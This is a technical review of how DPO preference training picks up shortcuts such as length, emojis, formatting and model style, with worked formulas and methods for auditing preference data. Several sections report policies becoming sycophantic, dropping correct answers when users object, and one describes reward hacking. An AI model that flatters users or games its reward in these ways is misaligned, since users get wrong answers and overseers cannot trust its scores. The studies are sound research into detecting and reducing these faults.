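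Moya and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with 1 billion parameters, on 5,000 pairs. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. They made one pass through the data in batches of eight, which took about 625 updates, and set β to 0.1. Each test set had 2,000 pairs.

| Test set | Overall accuracy | Accuracy for hotel A | Accuracy for hotel B |
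|---|---|---|---|
| Same correlation as in training | 92.25% | 89.54% | 94.88% |
| Correlation removed | 74.00% | 74.48% | 77.81% |
| Correlation reversed | 64.20% | 55.72% | 72.76% |

Accuracy fell by 18 points when the shortcuts stopped being informative and by another 10 when they were reversed, so most of the loss didn't require a reversal.

The policy learned something about utility, since it still scored above 50% in the reversed test. Separate runs with five random seeds gave a similar average on that test, 64.1%, with a standard deviation of 2.9 points. The figures for the two hotels suggest that the policy also leaned towards option B, and this mattered most when the shortcuts misled it. The score with the correlation removed may be slightly off, because the overall accuracy of 74.00% can't be the average of 74.48% and 77.81%.

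In this task, the shortcut is easier to use than the intended quality. To judge a hotel's utility, the policy has to combine price, distance, rating and amenities, and infer from the labels how much each one counts. Lobby size, which ranges from 500 to 5,000 square feet, gives nearly the same information in one number. If lobby size rose linearly with utility, two hotels with utilities of 0.5 and 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 would have lobbies of 2,750 and 3,200 square feet. A policy could pick the better hotel by comparing those two lobby sizes, even if one hotel were cheaper and the other closer.

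The model may also have favored some of the shortcuts before DPO. People who write about hotels tend to praise recent renovations and premium chains, and only the researchers' formula makes these irrelevant. The published comparison has no score for the model before DPO, so it doesn't show how much of the reliance on shortcuts came from preference training.

### Emojis in real answers

In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) used the same 1-billion-parameter model for a follow-up that planted a shortcut in less artificial text. They took pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public collection of safe and unsafe answers, and inserted different numbers of one emoji into the two answers in each pair. The safe answer was always the chosen one, and it usually had more emojis than the unsafe one in training and fewer in the reversed test.

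Even after the researchers added 500 randomly selected ties to the training data, the policy ranked only 59.3% of the reversed pairs correctly. Plain DPO probably did worse, since adding ties improved accuracy. An answer's safety can be judged from its text and has nothing to do with emojis, yet the emoji count still lowered the policy's ranking accuracy most of the way to chance. This is the best sign so far that the hotel result doesn't depend on an invented utility formula.

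The follow-up also included a new version of the hotel task, in which each hotel's utility depended on price, distance, star rating and a fixed random term. If the description doesn't reveal the random term, the policy can't work out the better hotel from the visible attributes alone. The shortcuts followed total utility, so they could supply the missing information.

### Why the two studies reached different results

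The choice of test probably matters most. Shuieh and colleagues tested on a wider range of problems than the models had seen in training, but they didn't make the planted pattern point to wrong answers. In the tests with reversed correlations, a model that relies on the shortcut makes mistakes. A test made up mostly of pairs where the shortcut agrees with the correct answer would miss many of those mistakes.

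The two studies also scored different behaviour. Shuieh and colleagues graded answers the policy wrote, so a policy with a weak preference for dates could still write correct answers. In the hotel task, the policy only chose between two options, so any weight on the shortcut could change a close decision. The Hamiltonian cycle experiment showed that how well a policy ranks answers can differ from how well it writes them, so neither study's scores can be used to predict what the other would have measured.

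The training data also differed in how clearly they showed the intended quality. The maths and document examples contrast an answer that completes the task with one that doesn't, and even in the 90% sets, a tenth of the examples lacked the planted pattern. In the hotel data, utility and the shortcuts almost always predicted the same label, so DPO could fit most of the labels without learning utility, the harder feature.

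The models' prior knowledge may explain some of the rest. Llama's instruction-tuned models could already do arithmetic and answer questions about a passage, and a short DPO run was unlikely to disturb those skills. The formula for hotel utility was new to them, so the 1-billion-parameter model had to learn it from the same 5,000 pairs that taught it the shortcuts. Model size could matter too, but no one has run the reversed hotel test on larger models or reported an emoji test at 70 billion parameters.

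These differences make the results compatible. DPO can learn a shortcut strongly enough to spoil its ranking when the correlation reverses, and training data full of planted patterns can still leave ordinary test scores unchanged. A developer who expects the shortcut to reverse therefore can't take reassurance from Shuieh and colleagues' results. The hotel results are also no basis for predicting how much accuracy a large model would lose on familiar tasks.

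### Labels that contradict quality

In both studies, the preference labels followed the intended quality. The planted features predicted which answer was better, and no judge rewarded a worse answer for having more of them. So neither study tested systematic label error, such as the labeller's preference for a long apology that gives the wrong delivery date. Neither study used natural text, where length, tone and accuracy are hard to separate.

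Most controlled studies of wrong labels create them by flipping labels at random. *PLC-DPO* (2026), for example, swapped the chosen and rejected answers with probabilities of 5%, 10%, 20% and 30% when training a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and *TUR-DPO* also used random flips. Luo and colleagues considered errors that depend on the answers' features, but their argument is mathematical and doesn't involve answers written in ordinary language.

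Curci and colleagues used more natural text, keeping the prompts fixed and changing which models wrote the answers. When Qwen3-4B wrote every chosen answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one, the chosen answer was longer in 82% of pairs, compared with 55% in the original data. Of six other models trained on the new pairs, three got worse on benchmarks, and the rest stayed level or improved much less than with the original data. Changing the writers also changes the answers' quality and style, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of length. Pairs written by OLMo 2 models also gave weak results, although the chosen answer was longer in fewer than half of them.

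To test the effect of systematic label error, researchers would need natural answers whose quality trusted people had already checked. For the support desk, they could take 1,000 pairs of such answers, half of them conflict pairs, and reverse 200 labels, all on pairs where the accurate answer is shorter. In a control set, they would reverse 200 labels at random. They could then compare the two DPO policies with the untrained model on how they rank agreement and conflict pairs and on whether their own replies give the right delivery date. Because both sets would have the same number of wrong labels, any difference between the two policies beyond normal variation across repeated runs would come from where the errors fell.

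## What have natural shortcuts done to DPO policies?

In ordinary preference data, labels often favour a shortcut only slightly. DPO can still turn that slight bias into a strong one in the policy's answers.

Suppose the support desk's judges compare ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ in length, and pick the longer answer 62% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, length then adds

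$$c = \log\frac{0.62}{0.38}\approx 0.49$$

to the long answer's reward. The optimal policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales. If a prompt has one long and one short answer of equal quality, the quality part of the reward cancels from the odds:

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{long})}{\pi^*(\text{short})} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{long})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{short})}\; e^{c/\beta} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{long})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{short})}\left(\frac{0.62}{0.38}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

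When β is 0.1, the optimal policy's odds of writing the long answer are the reference policy's odds multiplied by the label odds (1.63 to 1) to the tenth power, or about 134. If the reference policy writes the long answer 10% of the time, its odds are 1 to 9, so the optimal policy's odds are about 15 to 1 and it writes the long answer about 94% of the time. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) derives the same factor, $e^{c/\beta}$, for any attribute that annotators favour.

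The next table gives the share of long answers for other settings, always starting from 10%.

| How often labels favour the long answer in ties | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 12% | 20% | 36% |
| 55% | 14% | 45% | 86% |
| 62% | 23% | 94% | over 99.9% |

A ranking test would miss most of this. Length adds 0.49 to the implicit reward whatever the value of β, so the optimal policy still ranks a short answer first when its quality lead is more than 0.49. The exponent also magnifies quality. If the short answer's quality lead is 1, its net lead is 0.51, and with β at 0.1 its odds rise by a factor of about 165. The damage occurs on prompts with several answers of similar quality, where length determines which one the policy writes.

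Real training runs may stop well short of the optimum. A policy that has learned half of the 0.49 when training ends would write long answers 56% of the time, and one that has learned a quarter would do so 27% of the time. A small collection allows fewer updates in a single pass and gives the policy fewer examples from which to generalize a preference for length to new prompts. It also makes the result less predictable. With only 100 ties, the standard error of $c$ is about 0.21, and the optimal share of long answers ranges from 65% to 99% within one standard error.

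Ferrara and colleagues tested the amplification with a planted bias. They signed UltraFeedback answers with first names that signal a gender and an ethnicity, then simulated 60 annotators whose average bias towards the favoured names was close to 1 in log-odds, which means choosing the answer with the favoured name 73% of the time when quality is equal. Before DPO, the policy used favoured and other names equally often. Afterwards, it chose a favoured name with probability 0.96, a shift of about 3.2 in log-odds. That would be the full predicted shift if β were about 0.31, but only a third of it if β were 0.1.

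### Answers twice as long

Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) were the first to measure length bias in DPO, in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on Anthropic's HH dialogues and on human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. The chosen answers were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens versus 75.7 for the dialogues and 37.9 versus 35.2 for the summaries. Yet the trained policies wrote answers about twice as long on average, far outside the usual range of the training data. Smaller values of β gave longer answers.

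A rough calculation shows how so small a lead can have this effect. Suppose that length alone predicts the labels, that the two lengths in a pair are independent with variance $s^2$, and that lengths follow a bell curve. If chosen answers are longer by $\mu$ tokens on average, the linear theory gives each token a reward of about $\mu/s^2$. The optimal policy then multiplies the probability of an answer with $L$ tokens by $e^{\mu L/(\beta s^2)}$, which moves the average length by

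$$s^2\cdot\frac{\mu}{\beta s^2} = \frac{\mu}{\beta}.$$

For the summaries, a lead of 2.7 tokens would add 27 tokens to an average of about 37 if β is 0.1, but only 5 if β is 0.5. The lengths of the dialogue answers have a long tail, so the same kind of reweighting lengthens them by more than this rule predicts.

Stopping early would not have helped much. Park and colleagues tracked one dialogue run, with β at 0.1, over two passes through the dataset. Answers became almost twice as long within the first 10% of the first pass, or roughly 17,000 pairs, which is about as many as the whole DPO stage of *Limite 1B* used. The policy's win rate against the dataset's chosen answers, as judged by GPT-4, also peaked at that point, while length and distance from the reference policy kept growing. Park and colleagues suspect that the policy first exploited GPT-4's bias toward long answers and then failed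 to learn subtler features.

They also trained policies with a length penalty in the loss. At the same β, the penalty made answers much shorter without a statistically significant change in win rate. The extra length had therefore added little that even a judge biased toward long answers would reward. Among policies with the same average length, those trained with a low β and a penalty had win rates close to 20% higher on dialogues, and close to 15% higher on summaries, than those kept short by a high β.

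The implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on answers from the collection, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variation on answers that the trained policy wrote. Reward accuracy on held-out pairs from the collection could therefore look normal while the policy's replies kept getting longer.

### What length-normalised losses have changed

Some recent DPO recipes average the implicit reward over an answer's tokens instead of summing it. Suppose training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.02 in two answers, one of 100 tokens and the other of 300. With β at 0.1, the summed rewards are 0.2 and 0.6, so the longer answer gets a higher reward for the same per-token change. Averaging gives both answers the same reward. *Limite 1B* uses the averaged loss for this reason. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey, describes a similar correction in SimPO, a related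 method that uses no reference policy.

Reports on the averaged loss are mixed. According to *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025), it produces more concise answers and more stable training. But *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) found that adding length normalisation to its own variant of DPO significantly lowered scores on two chat benchmarks, MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. It also points out that averaging effectively lowers β, so developers have to choose β again when they switch losses.

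Averaging removes only the advantage of summing over more tokens. If judges prefer long answers, their labels still correlate with length, and a policy can fit those labels by favouring the words and layouts that long answers tend to contain.

Reward models can also be biased towards short answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five explicit reward models, not DPO policies, on school maths problems. An older model, DeBERTa, picked the correct solution 83.7% of the time when it was verbose and 49.5% when it was concise. The other four were 7.5 to 25 percentage points more accurate when the correct solution was concise. If a developer used one of those four to label pairs, penalising length in the loss could make a bias towards brevity worse.

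### When the larger model always wins

For part of OLMo 3's data, the developers used no judge and always chose the answer from the larger of two models in the same family. This practice is based on the "delta learning hypothesis" that Geng and colleagues proposed in 2025, which says a policy can learn from the difference in quality between two models even if neither is better than the policy. In their experiments, such pairs often matched a judge's preferences and led to similar improvements.

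Curci and colleagues dispute how far this works, because the two models' habits of style also predict the label. Let $p_c$ be the share of the larger model's answers that have some feature, such as bullet points, and $p_r$ the share for the smaller model. A classifier that sees only this feature picks the answer that has it, and guesses if both or neither do. If the models write independently, its accuracy is

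$$p_c(1-p_r) + \tfrac12\big[p_c p_r + (1-p_c)(1-p_r)\big] = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,(p_c-p_r).$$

When the larger model uses the feature less often, the classifier picks the answer without it, so the general formula uses the absolute difference $|p_c-p_r|$. Adding more pairs from the same two models does not change this accuracy.

An average over all prompts can hide the problem. Suppose the larger model uses bullet points in 60% of its coding answers and 20% of its maths answers, and the smaller model does the reverse. If half the prompts are about code, bullet points predict 50% of the labels overall, which looks harmless because it is no better than chance. But a classifier that picks the answer with bullet points for code and the one without them for maths, guessing when the two answers match, reaches 70%, and a language model can easily distinguish code from maths.

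Choosing each pair's two models from a larger pool weakens the shortcut, because the model that uses more bullet points sometimes writes the rejected answer. But if better models across the pool tend to write longer answers, length will still predict the label.

Curci and colleagues took a public DPO collection with answers from many models and labels from a language-model judge. They kept its prompts and had single pairs of models write new answers. Then they trained OLMo 2 1B, the model the collection was designed for, on each version. They also trained four other models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They tested OLMo 2 1B on four benchmarks and the other models on seven. The last column shows the average change for the other four models across their seven benchmarks.

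| Writers of chosen and rejected answers | Chosen answer longer | Change in OLMo 2 1B's score | Average change for four other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many models, ranked by a judge | 55% | +4.8 | +2.5 |
| Qwen3 4B and 0.6B | 82% | +0.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 32B and 0.6B | 81% | +0.7 | +0.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B and 9B | 87% | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B and 1B | 48% | −0.9 | +0.5 |
| OLMo 2 32B and 1B | 44% | −0.4 | +1.0 |

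Across the five single pairs, OLMo 2 1B's average change was −0.14 points. Length bias cannot fully explain this result, because the two OLMo 2 pairs had almost none and were still among the worst for OLMo 2 1B. The rejected answers in those pairs came from a model closely related to it, so DPO may have trained it away from its own way of writing. The other four models did slightly better with the OLMo 2 32B and 1B pair than with the strongly length-biased pairs, but they still gained much less than with the original data.

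Other habits of style also identified the writers. Curci and colleagues recorded 11 formatting features other than length in answers to GSM8K maths problems, including bold text, numbered lists, boxed results and the number of LaTeX symbols. A logistic regression on these features alone reached an AUROC of 83% for an OLMo 2 pair and 100% for a pair they chose as an extreme case. AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a random chosen answer above a random rejected one, so guessing gives 50%. At 100%, formatting alone separated the chosen answers from the rejected ones without error, whether or not the arithmetic was right.

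### Did the style cause the damage?

With the length-normalised DPO loss, reward accuracy during training was about 27% higher on single-pair data than on the original collection, but benchmark scores improved less. Curci and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that reward accuracy and margins rise without a matching rise in benchmark scores.

Their argument depends on both kinds of data having the same difference in quality between chosen and rejected answers. But different models wrote the answers, and those from a 32-billion-parameter model may be obviously better than those from a 0.6-billion-parameter one. An obvious difference in quality would also raise reward accuracy, but it would not by itself explain the weaker benchmark results, so style remains a plausible cause.

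The training settings complicate the comparison too. Single-pair data often caused severe losses at learning rates that worked well with the original data. Curci and colleagues therefore tried lower rates for that data, down to a hundredth of the highest rate they had tried. They chose the best settings using separate benchmarks. An average change near zero could partly mean that the selected policies had hardly changed, while the policies that did change had got worse.

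No experiment removed only the style features. Curci and colleagues considered this impractical because the features differ between subjects and nobody can list them all in advance. They tested the explanation indirectly by drawing answers from nine models instead of two. Since size no longer predicted quality across model families, they sorted the models into three tiers by benchmark scores and, without using a judge, always took the chosen answer from the higher tier.

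| Trained model | Average over single pairs | Nine models, no judge | Original data with a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | +0.55 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +0.82 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +0.15 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.14 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

The larger pool helped three of the four models, closing 16% to 39% of their gap to the original data. Most of the gain came from IFEval, which tests whether answers obey explicit instructions. On average across the other six benchmarks, Qwen2 and Gemma 2 did better with the larger pool than with single pairs, while Qwen1.5 and Mistral did worse. The new pool also changed which models wrote the answers and how much the answers differed in quality, so the gains can't be attributed to diversity alone.

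The dispute over delta learning therefore remains open. Curci and colleagues have shown that single-pair data can do much worse than judged data from many models, at least for trained models of up to 8 billion parameters, but not that it always does. OLMo 3's developers found the two kinds of data complementary and used equal amounts of both.

Judged data also have faults. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) scored five public DPO collections with an independent reward model. In four of them, only 70% to 80% of the chosen answers scored higher than the rejected ones. The reward model may be wrong in some of the pairs where it disagreed with the label, since it can have shortcuts too. DPO training on each of the five collections still raised the average score over 14 benchmarks for both models in the main comparison. Ordinary benchmark scores can therefore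 improve even when many labels are doubtful.

### Formatting

Few studies measure how formatting in natural labels changes a DPO policy's own answers. Ferrara and colleagues did so with MultiPref, a collection of 30,847 judgments by 227 human annotators. They counted an answer as formatted if it contained Markdown, the markup for headings, bold text and lists. They counted it as long if it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other answer in the pair.

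The annotators favoured longer answers and Markdown. Ferrara and colleagues used DPO to train models with 0.5 billion and 8 billion parameters, and both models learned these preferences. We can't tell from the votes how much of the preference for Markdown was bias, because some of the formatting may have made answers more useful.

### Agreement with the user

A model is sycophantic when it tells users what they want to hear. One common test is to object to a model's correct answer and see whether the model gives it up. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* applied this test to OLMo 3 7B after each stage of training. It used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every tested model had first answered correctly, and 11 objections, ranging from "Are you sure?" to a demand that the model admit its mistake.

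OLMo 3 switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after DPO. Later reinforcement learning left the rate about the same. To find the source, the researchers repeated the DPO stage with parts of its data. Training on the single-pair part, in which Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen answer and Qwen3-0.6B every rejected one, gave a rate of 35%. Training on the part with answers from many models and GPT-4.1 as the judge produced less than half of the original increase. When the researchers reversed the labels in the single-pair part, the rate fell to 0.6%.

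The two writers explain why this might happen. Qwen3-32B gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. If model $C$ writes every chosen answer and model $R$ every rejected one, the reward that best fits the labels is

$$r(y) = \log\frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)}.$$

If $C$ is three times as likely as $R$ to write an answer, that answer gets a reward of log 3, regardless of why. DPO therefore rewards every difference between the two writers, including those nobody wanted to teach.

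The researchers trained 15 policies on answers from different pairs of models. The log of the ratio between the two models' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the policies' sycophancy rates. This correlation is confounded because larger models tend to be more capable and more sycophantic, so pairs with a large gap in sycophancy often differ greatly in other ways too. The reversed labels are stronger evidence that the direction of the comparison matters.

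The training pairs contained almost no open sycophancy. Only 4% were conversations with several turns, and only 11 examples included a user correcting a fact. A language-model judge found agreement with the user's view in 5.9% of chosen answers and 6.4% of rejected ones. When exactly one answer in a pair accepted a user's false claim, the label favoured that answer 10.6% of the time. Agreement did not predict the label, so it was not a shortcut by the definition used here. The policy seems to have become sycophantic by learning the larger model's general manner of answering.

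Six other preference losses, including KTO and SimPO, raised sycophancy at least as much as DPO did on the same data, so the effect is not specific to DPO. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone raised it less than half as much. DPO needed at least 75,000 single-pair examples to reach the sycophancy of the original DPO model.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Blame The Preferences* that the preference stage is not the main source of sycophancy. They tested three open model families on three benchmarks after each stage of training. The preference stage raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. After supervised fine-tuning, every model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training.

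The SmolLM3 family used APO, a different preference method, and its scores never rose at that stage. All four increases came from the two families that used DPO. The table shows their sycophancy scores, in per cent, before and after DPO.

| Benchmark | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Giving up a correct answer | 60.5 → 63.8 | 50.9 → 45.1 |
| Agreeing with the user's opinion | 79.6 → 81.8 | 84.8 → 92.0 |
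| Flattering or sparing the user in personal advice | 83.9 → 87.9 | 74.5 → 73.7 |

DPO raised the score in four of six cases, and the average change over all six was about +1.7 points. These changes are small compared with the jump from 12% to 32% in the other study. Both studies measured whether OLMo 3 gave up correct answers, but they applied different pressure. Yang and colleagues used four increasingly forceful objections, ending with invented justifications and citations. Before DPO, the fine-tuned model gave in to these 60.5% of the time, compared with 12% for the other study's brief objections. The brief objections could therefore reveal a weakness after DPO that the stronger pressure had already exposed before it.

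Both studies found that Tülu 3, whose DPO data came from many models and a judge, gave up correct answers slightly less often after DPO. When researchers in the first study replaced the answers in that data with answers from a single pair of models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, the rate more than doubled from its level after supervised fine-tuning. How developers build the preference pairs therefore seems to matter more than whether they use DPO.

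Even labels meant to reduce sycophancy may not change how often a policy endorses what users do. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with DPO on preferences inferred from how people had answered the same prompts. Training met its own objective, but on new open-ended questions it changed which users the policy endorsed without significantly changing how many, and the policy did not reach the target rate of endorsing users' actions.

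Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They found a direction in each model's internal activations that separates sycophantic from other answers, then measured how strongly each training example pointed that way. Chosen answers scored higher than rejected ones in all three families, so the preference labels did favour this direction. But the fine-tuning data scored about as high on average, and OLMo 3 was trained on 17 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference pairs. Counting examples may understate DPO's contribution, because in the other study the same chosen answers raised sycophancy much more when used for DPO than for fine-tuning. Many of the fine-tuning examples also came from larger models that had gone through preference training, and Yang and colleagues could not trace how much of those models' sycophancy came from preference labels.

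## Which checks on the data would reveal a shortcut before training?

A developer can look for shortcuts in the preference pairs before training on them. The easiest check is to try to predict the labels from surface features such as length. If these features predict the labels, trusted raters can rejudge a sample of the pairs to find out whether the labels are wrong or longer answers tend to be better. Neither check finds features that nobody thought to measure, so the third check is to search for such features.

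### Predicting the labels from surface features

For each pair of answers, the developer counts features that can be measured without judging quality, such as words, headings, bullet points, emojis, apologies and statements of agreement with the user. If several models wrote the answers, the developer also records which model wrote each one. The developer must then shuffle the order of the answers, so that position doesn't reveal the label, before fitting a logistic regression that predicts the label from the differences between the two answers. The classifier must be tested on prompts that weren't used to fit it.

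If the labels are unrelated to these features, accuracy on 1,000 test pairs will fall between 47% and 53% about 95% of the time. A result well above that range means a policy could fit many of the labels without learning the intended quality. In the extreme case, a style classifier that Curci and colleagues ran on single-pair data separated one set perfectly.

The developer should repeat the test within each domain, because opposite habits in different domains can cancel out and a habit confined to one domain can disappear in the average. A language model can sort the prompts by domain, as Djuhera and colleagues showed by using one to sort public DPO collections into 12 task categories. Maths made up 29% of one collection, ORPO. If a feature predicted 70% of the maths labels in that collection and did no better than chance on the rest, its overall accuracy would be only 56%. Results are noisier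 in small domains. With 100 test pairs, the chance range widens to 40–60%, and about one in 20 domains will fall outside it by luck.

Weak preferences are harder to detect, but DPO can amplify them. Even if every pair were a tie, a developer would need about 4,900 pairs to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 52% preference for longer answers from no preference.

A feature can predict the labels accurately even when none of them are wrong. Of the three support-desk sets with different faults, length predicted the labels best in the one where every label was right. Low accuracy doesn't rule out a problem either, since DPO on OLMo 3's single-pair data made the policy more sycophantic even though agreement with the user did not predict the labels.

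### Relabelling conflict pairs

Conflict pairs can show whether the labels reward length or accuracy, but the developer can't identify these pairs without knowing which answer is better. In the support-desk set with systematic errors, all 200 wrong labels are among the 700 pairs in which the longer answer won. Relabeling the 300 pairs in which the shorter answer won would therefore find no errors.

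A random sample avoids this trap. Raters who cannot see the original label decide which answer is better or call the pair a tie. Their verdicts sort the sample into agreement pairs, conflict pairs and ties, and the developer then compares the verdicts with the labels. In this set, 400 random pairs would include about 200 conflict pairs, and the labels would match the raters' verdicts in about 60% of those. The 95% margin of error is

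$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.6\times 0.4}{200}}\approx 0.068,$$

or about 7 percentage points, so the true rate probably lies between 53% and 67%. Halving the margin would take four times as many pairs.

The comparison with agreement pairs matters more than whether the interval excludes 50%. Here the labels match the raters in every agreement pair, so the errors follow length. With random noise, about 80% of labels would match the raters in both groups, and in the correctly labeled set, 100% would. As the log-linear policy showed, a higher error rate in conflict pairs gives length some weight even when most labels in those pairs are right.

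Raters' mistakes can make correct labels look as if they reward a shortcut. In the set of 800 agreement pairs and 200 conflict pairs where every label is right, raters who misjudged 5% of pairs at random would move 40 agreement pairs into the conflict group, where the labels would look wrong, and 10 conflict pairs into the agreement group. The labels would then match the raters' judgments in only 190 of 230 apparent conflict pairs, or 83%. A majority vote among three independent raters per pair would raise this to 97%. Giving raters the order records, so that they can look up the delivery date, would also help.

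Pairs of equally good answers measure length bias most directly, because quality gives no reason to prefer either answer. If the longer answer is labelled as preferred in 124 of 200 such pairs, the 95% interval for that rate is about 55% to 69%. This is enough to establish a bias, but not to predict how often the policy will write long answers, because DPO amplifies the bias.

Relabelling needs people who can recognise the better answer and don't share the original judges' bias. If the new judges also like long apologies, they will confirm the faulty labels. Relabelling is expensive, but the developer can reuse the verdicts to test other features, such as formatting or tone, by sorting them again by each feature, though the developer has to name the feature first.

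### Letting the data suggest the features

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, replace the developer's list with features learned from the answers. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a vector as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. For an answer $y$ with embedding $e(y)$, this means

$$e(y)\approx\sum_j a_j(y)\,d_j,$$

where each $d_j$ is a direction in the embedding space and most of the strengths $a_j(y)$ are zero. A direction becomes readable when the answers that use it strongly have something in common, such as emojis. The differences in strength between two answers can then take the place of word counts in the classifier.

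The method separates the preferences a dataset can reveal from those its annotators express. If both answers in every pair were equally long, the labels could not show whether annotators cared about length. If lengths differed but did not predict the choices, the dataset could have revealed such a preference, but the annotators did not express one.

*Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* applies sparse autoencoders to six widely studied preference datasets and reports that 5 to 10 concepts account for much of the preference signal. One example is a response of several paragraphs with headers. A person can review ten such concepts, decide which ones the labels were meant to reward, and send the rest to the raters. For labels from model judges, *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* found that sparse autoencoders recovered much more interpretable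 features than the alternatives it tested. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes a training pipeline in which users review the concepts that separate preferred from rejected answers before optimisation starts, and reports that this review found undesirable signals in existing preference data.

These methods find features that predict the label, but a person still has to decide whether each feature is a shortcut. They can also miss whatever the embedding leaves out. For example, an embedding is unlikely to record whether a delivery date matches the order database. Accuracy would then be missing from the list of concepts, and length could rank high partly because it correlates with accuracy.

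### Asking a second judge

Another way to search for shortcuts without naming a feature is to score every answer with an independent reward model and look at the pairs where it disagrees with the label. Djuhera and colleagues made this comparison and found 70–80% agreement in four public collections. Their fifth collection, Code-Preference-Pairs, had fewer disagreements, perhaps because missing features and syntax errors are easy to spot. A brief check with a different reward model gave similar results.

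A developer can also check the size of the score differences. In HelpSteer, they clustered near zero, which suggests that many pairs contain answers of similar quality. In some pairs from Code-Preference-Pairs, the code in both answers worked identically, but the chosen answer added commentary. If the developer wants only working code, these pairs are ties, and training on them teaches the policy to comment more.

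The method misses any bias that the reward model shares with the original judge. If both prefer long answers, they will agree on the conflict pairs with wrong labels. Disagreements are a good place to look for mistakes, but a developer who relabels only the pairs where the two disagree will miss the mistakes they share.

### Labels that contradict their neighbours

Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, audited HH-RLHF by looking for labels that conflict with those of similar pairs. Their method approximates the Shapley value from game theory, which credits each player with its average contribution over all possible teams. Computing this directly for training data would mean retraining a model on a huge number of subsets, so they instead put one labelled pair into a model's prompt and measure how it changes the model's prediction for another.

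For each of the 160,800 training pairs, they found the 15 pairs with the most similar prompts. Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, received the conversation with both answers and gave a probability to the answer that the human had chosen. It then repeated the prediction with one labelled neighbour shown first. The influence of neighbour $j$ on pair $i$ is

$$\Delta_{i,j}=\log P(\text{label}_i\mid \text{pair}_j,\text{label}_j,\text{pair}_i)-\log P(\text{label}_i\mid \text{pair}_i).$$

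If a neighbour lowers the probability of the recorded choice from 50% to 20%, the influence is −0.92. Song and colleagues averaged this over the 15 neighbours, standardised the result within the neighbourhood, and flagged the 8,500 most extreme pairs at either end. Similar pairs make the label less plausible at the negative end, while at the positive end they make it more plausible but only partly offset how implausible it was initially.

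Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared each flagged pair with the neighbour that contradicted it most. It confirmed a contradiction in 41% of cases and identified 3,873 flawed records. In one example from the test data, a user who has been drinking asks whether he can drive. The human label favours an answer that suggests trying it over one that recommends a bus or an Uber.

Gemini classified 32.4% of the flagged pairs as mislabeled, compared with 14.9% of randomly chosen pairs. The filter therefore finds errors at about twice the rate of random selection, but it misses most of them. By Gemini's standard, the 14.9% rate implies about 24,000 mislabeled pairs in the whole collection, and the filter flagged only 2,750 of these, or about one in nine.

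No person checked these verdicts. Song and colleagues also used Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8 to judge the test data, and all three models gave the same verdict on only 48% of pairs. The audit needs 9.7 hours of GPU time and 8,500 calls to the judging model, so computation isn't the main obstacle.

### What DPO does with contradictory and consistent labels

Song and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-9B with DPO on the whole collection, including the flawed pairs, and tracked groups of training pairs over one pass through the data. The table shows each group's results at step 1,200 of 1,254. An untrained policy has a loss of 0.693.

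| Training pairs | DPO loss | Reward accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sample of clean pairs | 0.543 | 71% |
| Flagged, then cleared by Gemini | 0.620 | 65% |
| All flagged pairs | 0.747 | 56% |
| Confirmed as flawed | 0.955 | 41% |

After training, the policy fitted the flawed pairs worse than before, even though it was trained on their labels. The implicit reward averaged −1.22 for the chosen answer and −1.00 for the rejected one, so on average the policy ranked the answers against the label. At step 100, flawed and clean pairs had almost the same loss, but the gradients of 57% of flawed pairs already opposed the direction in which training was about to move the policy, compared with 37% of clean pairs.

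Part of this may occur because Gemini and Qwen judge similarly, rather than because the data contain contradictions. Gemini did not influence the flagged group, which also fits badly, but Qwen's probabilities helped to select it.

DPO cannot fit contradictory labels on pairs that the policy cannot distinguish. Suppose 60% of the labels in a group of such pairs favour one kind of answer. The average loss is smallest when the policy gives that kind a 60% chance of being preferred. Each majority label then has a loss of −log 0.6, or 0.51, and each minority label has a loss of −log 0.4, or 0.92, so the minority labels can be identified by their higher loss.

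If all the labels favour the longer answer, the policy can push the loss towards zero on every pair, including those where the longer answer is wrong. The late-order example, which was labelled wrongly, had a loss of 0.44. That is lower than the average for the clean pairs in HH-RLHF, so a developer looking for high losses would miss it.

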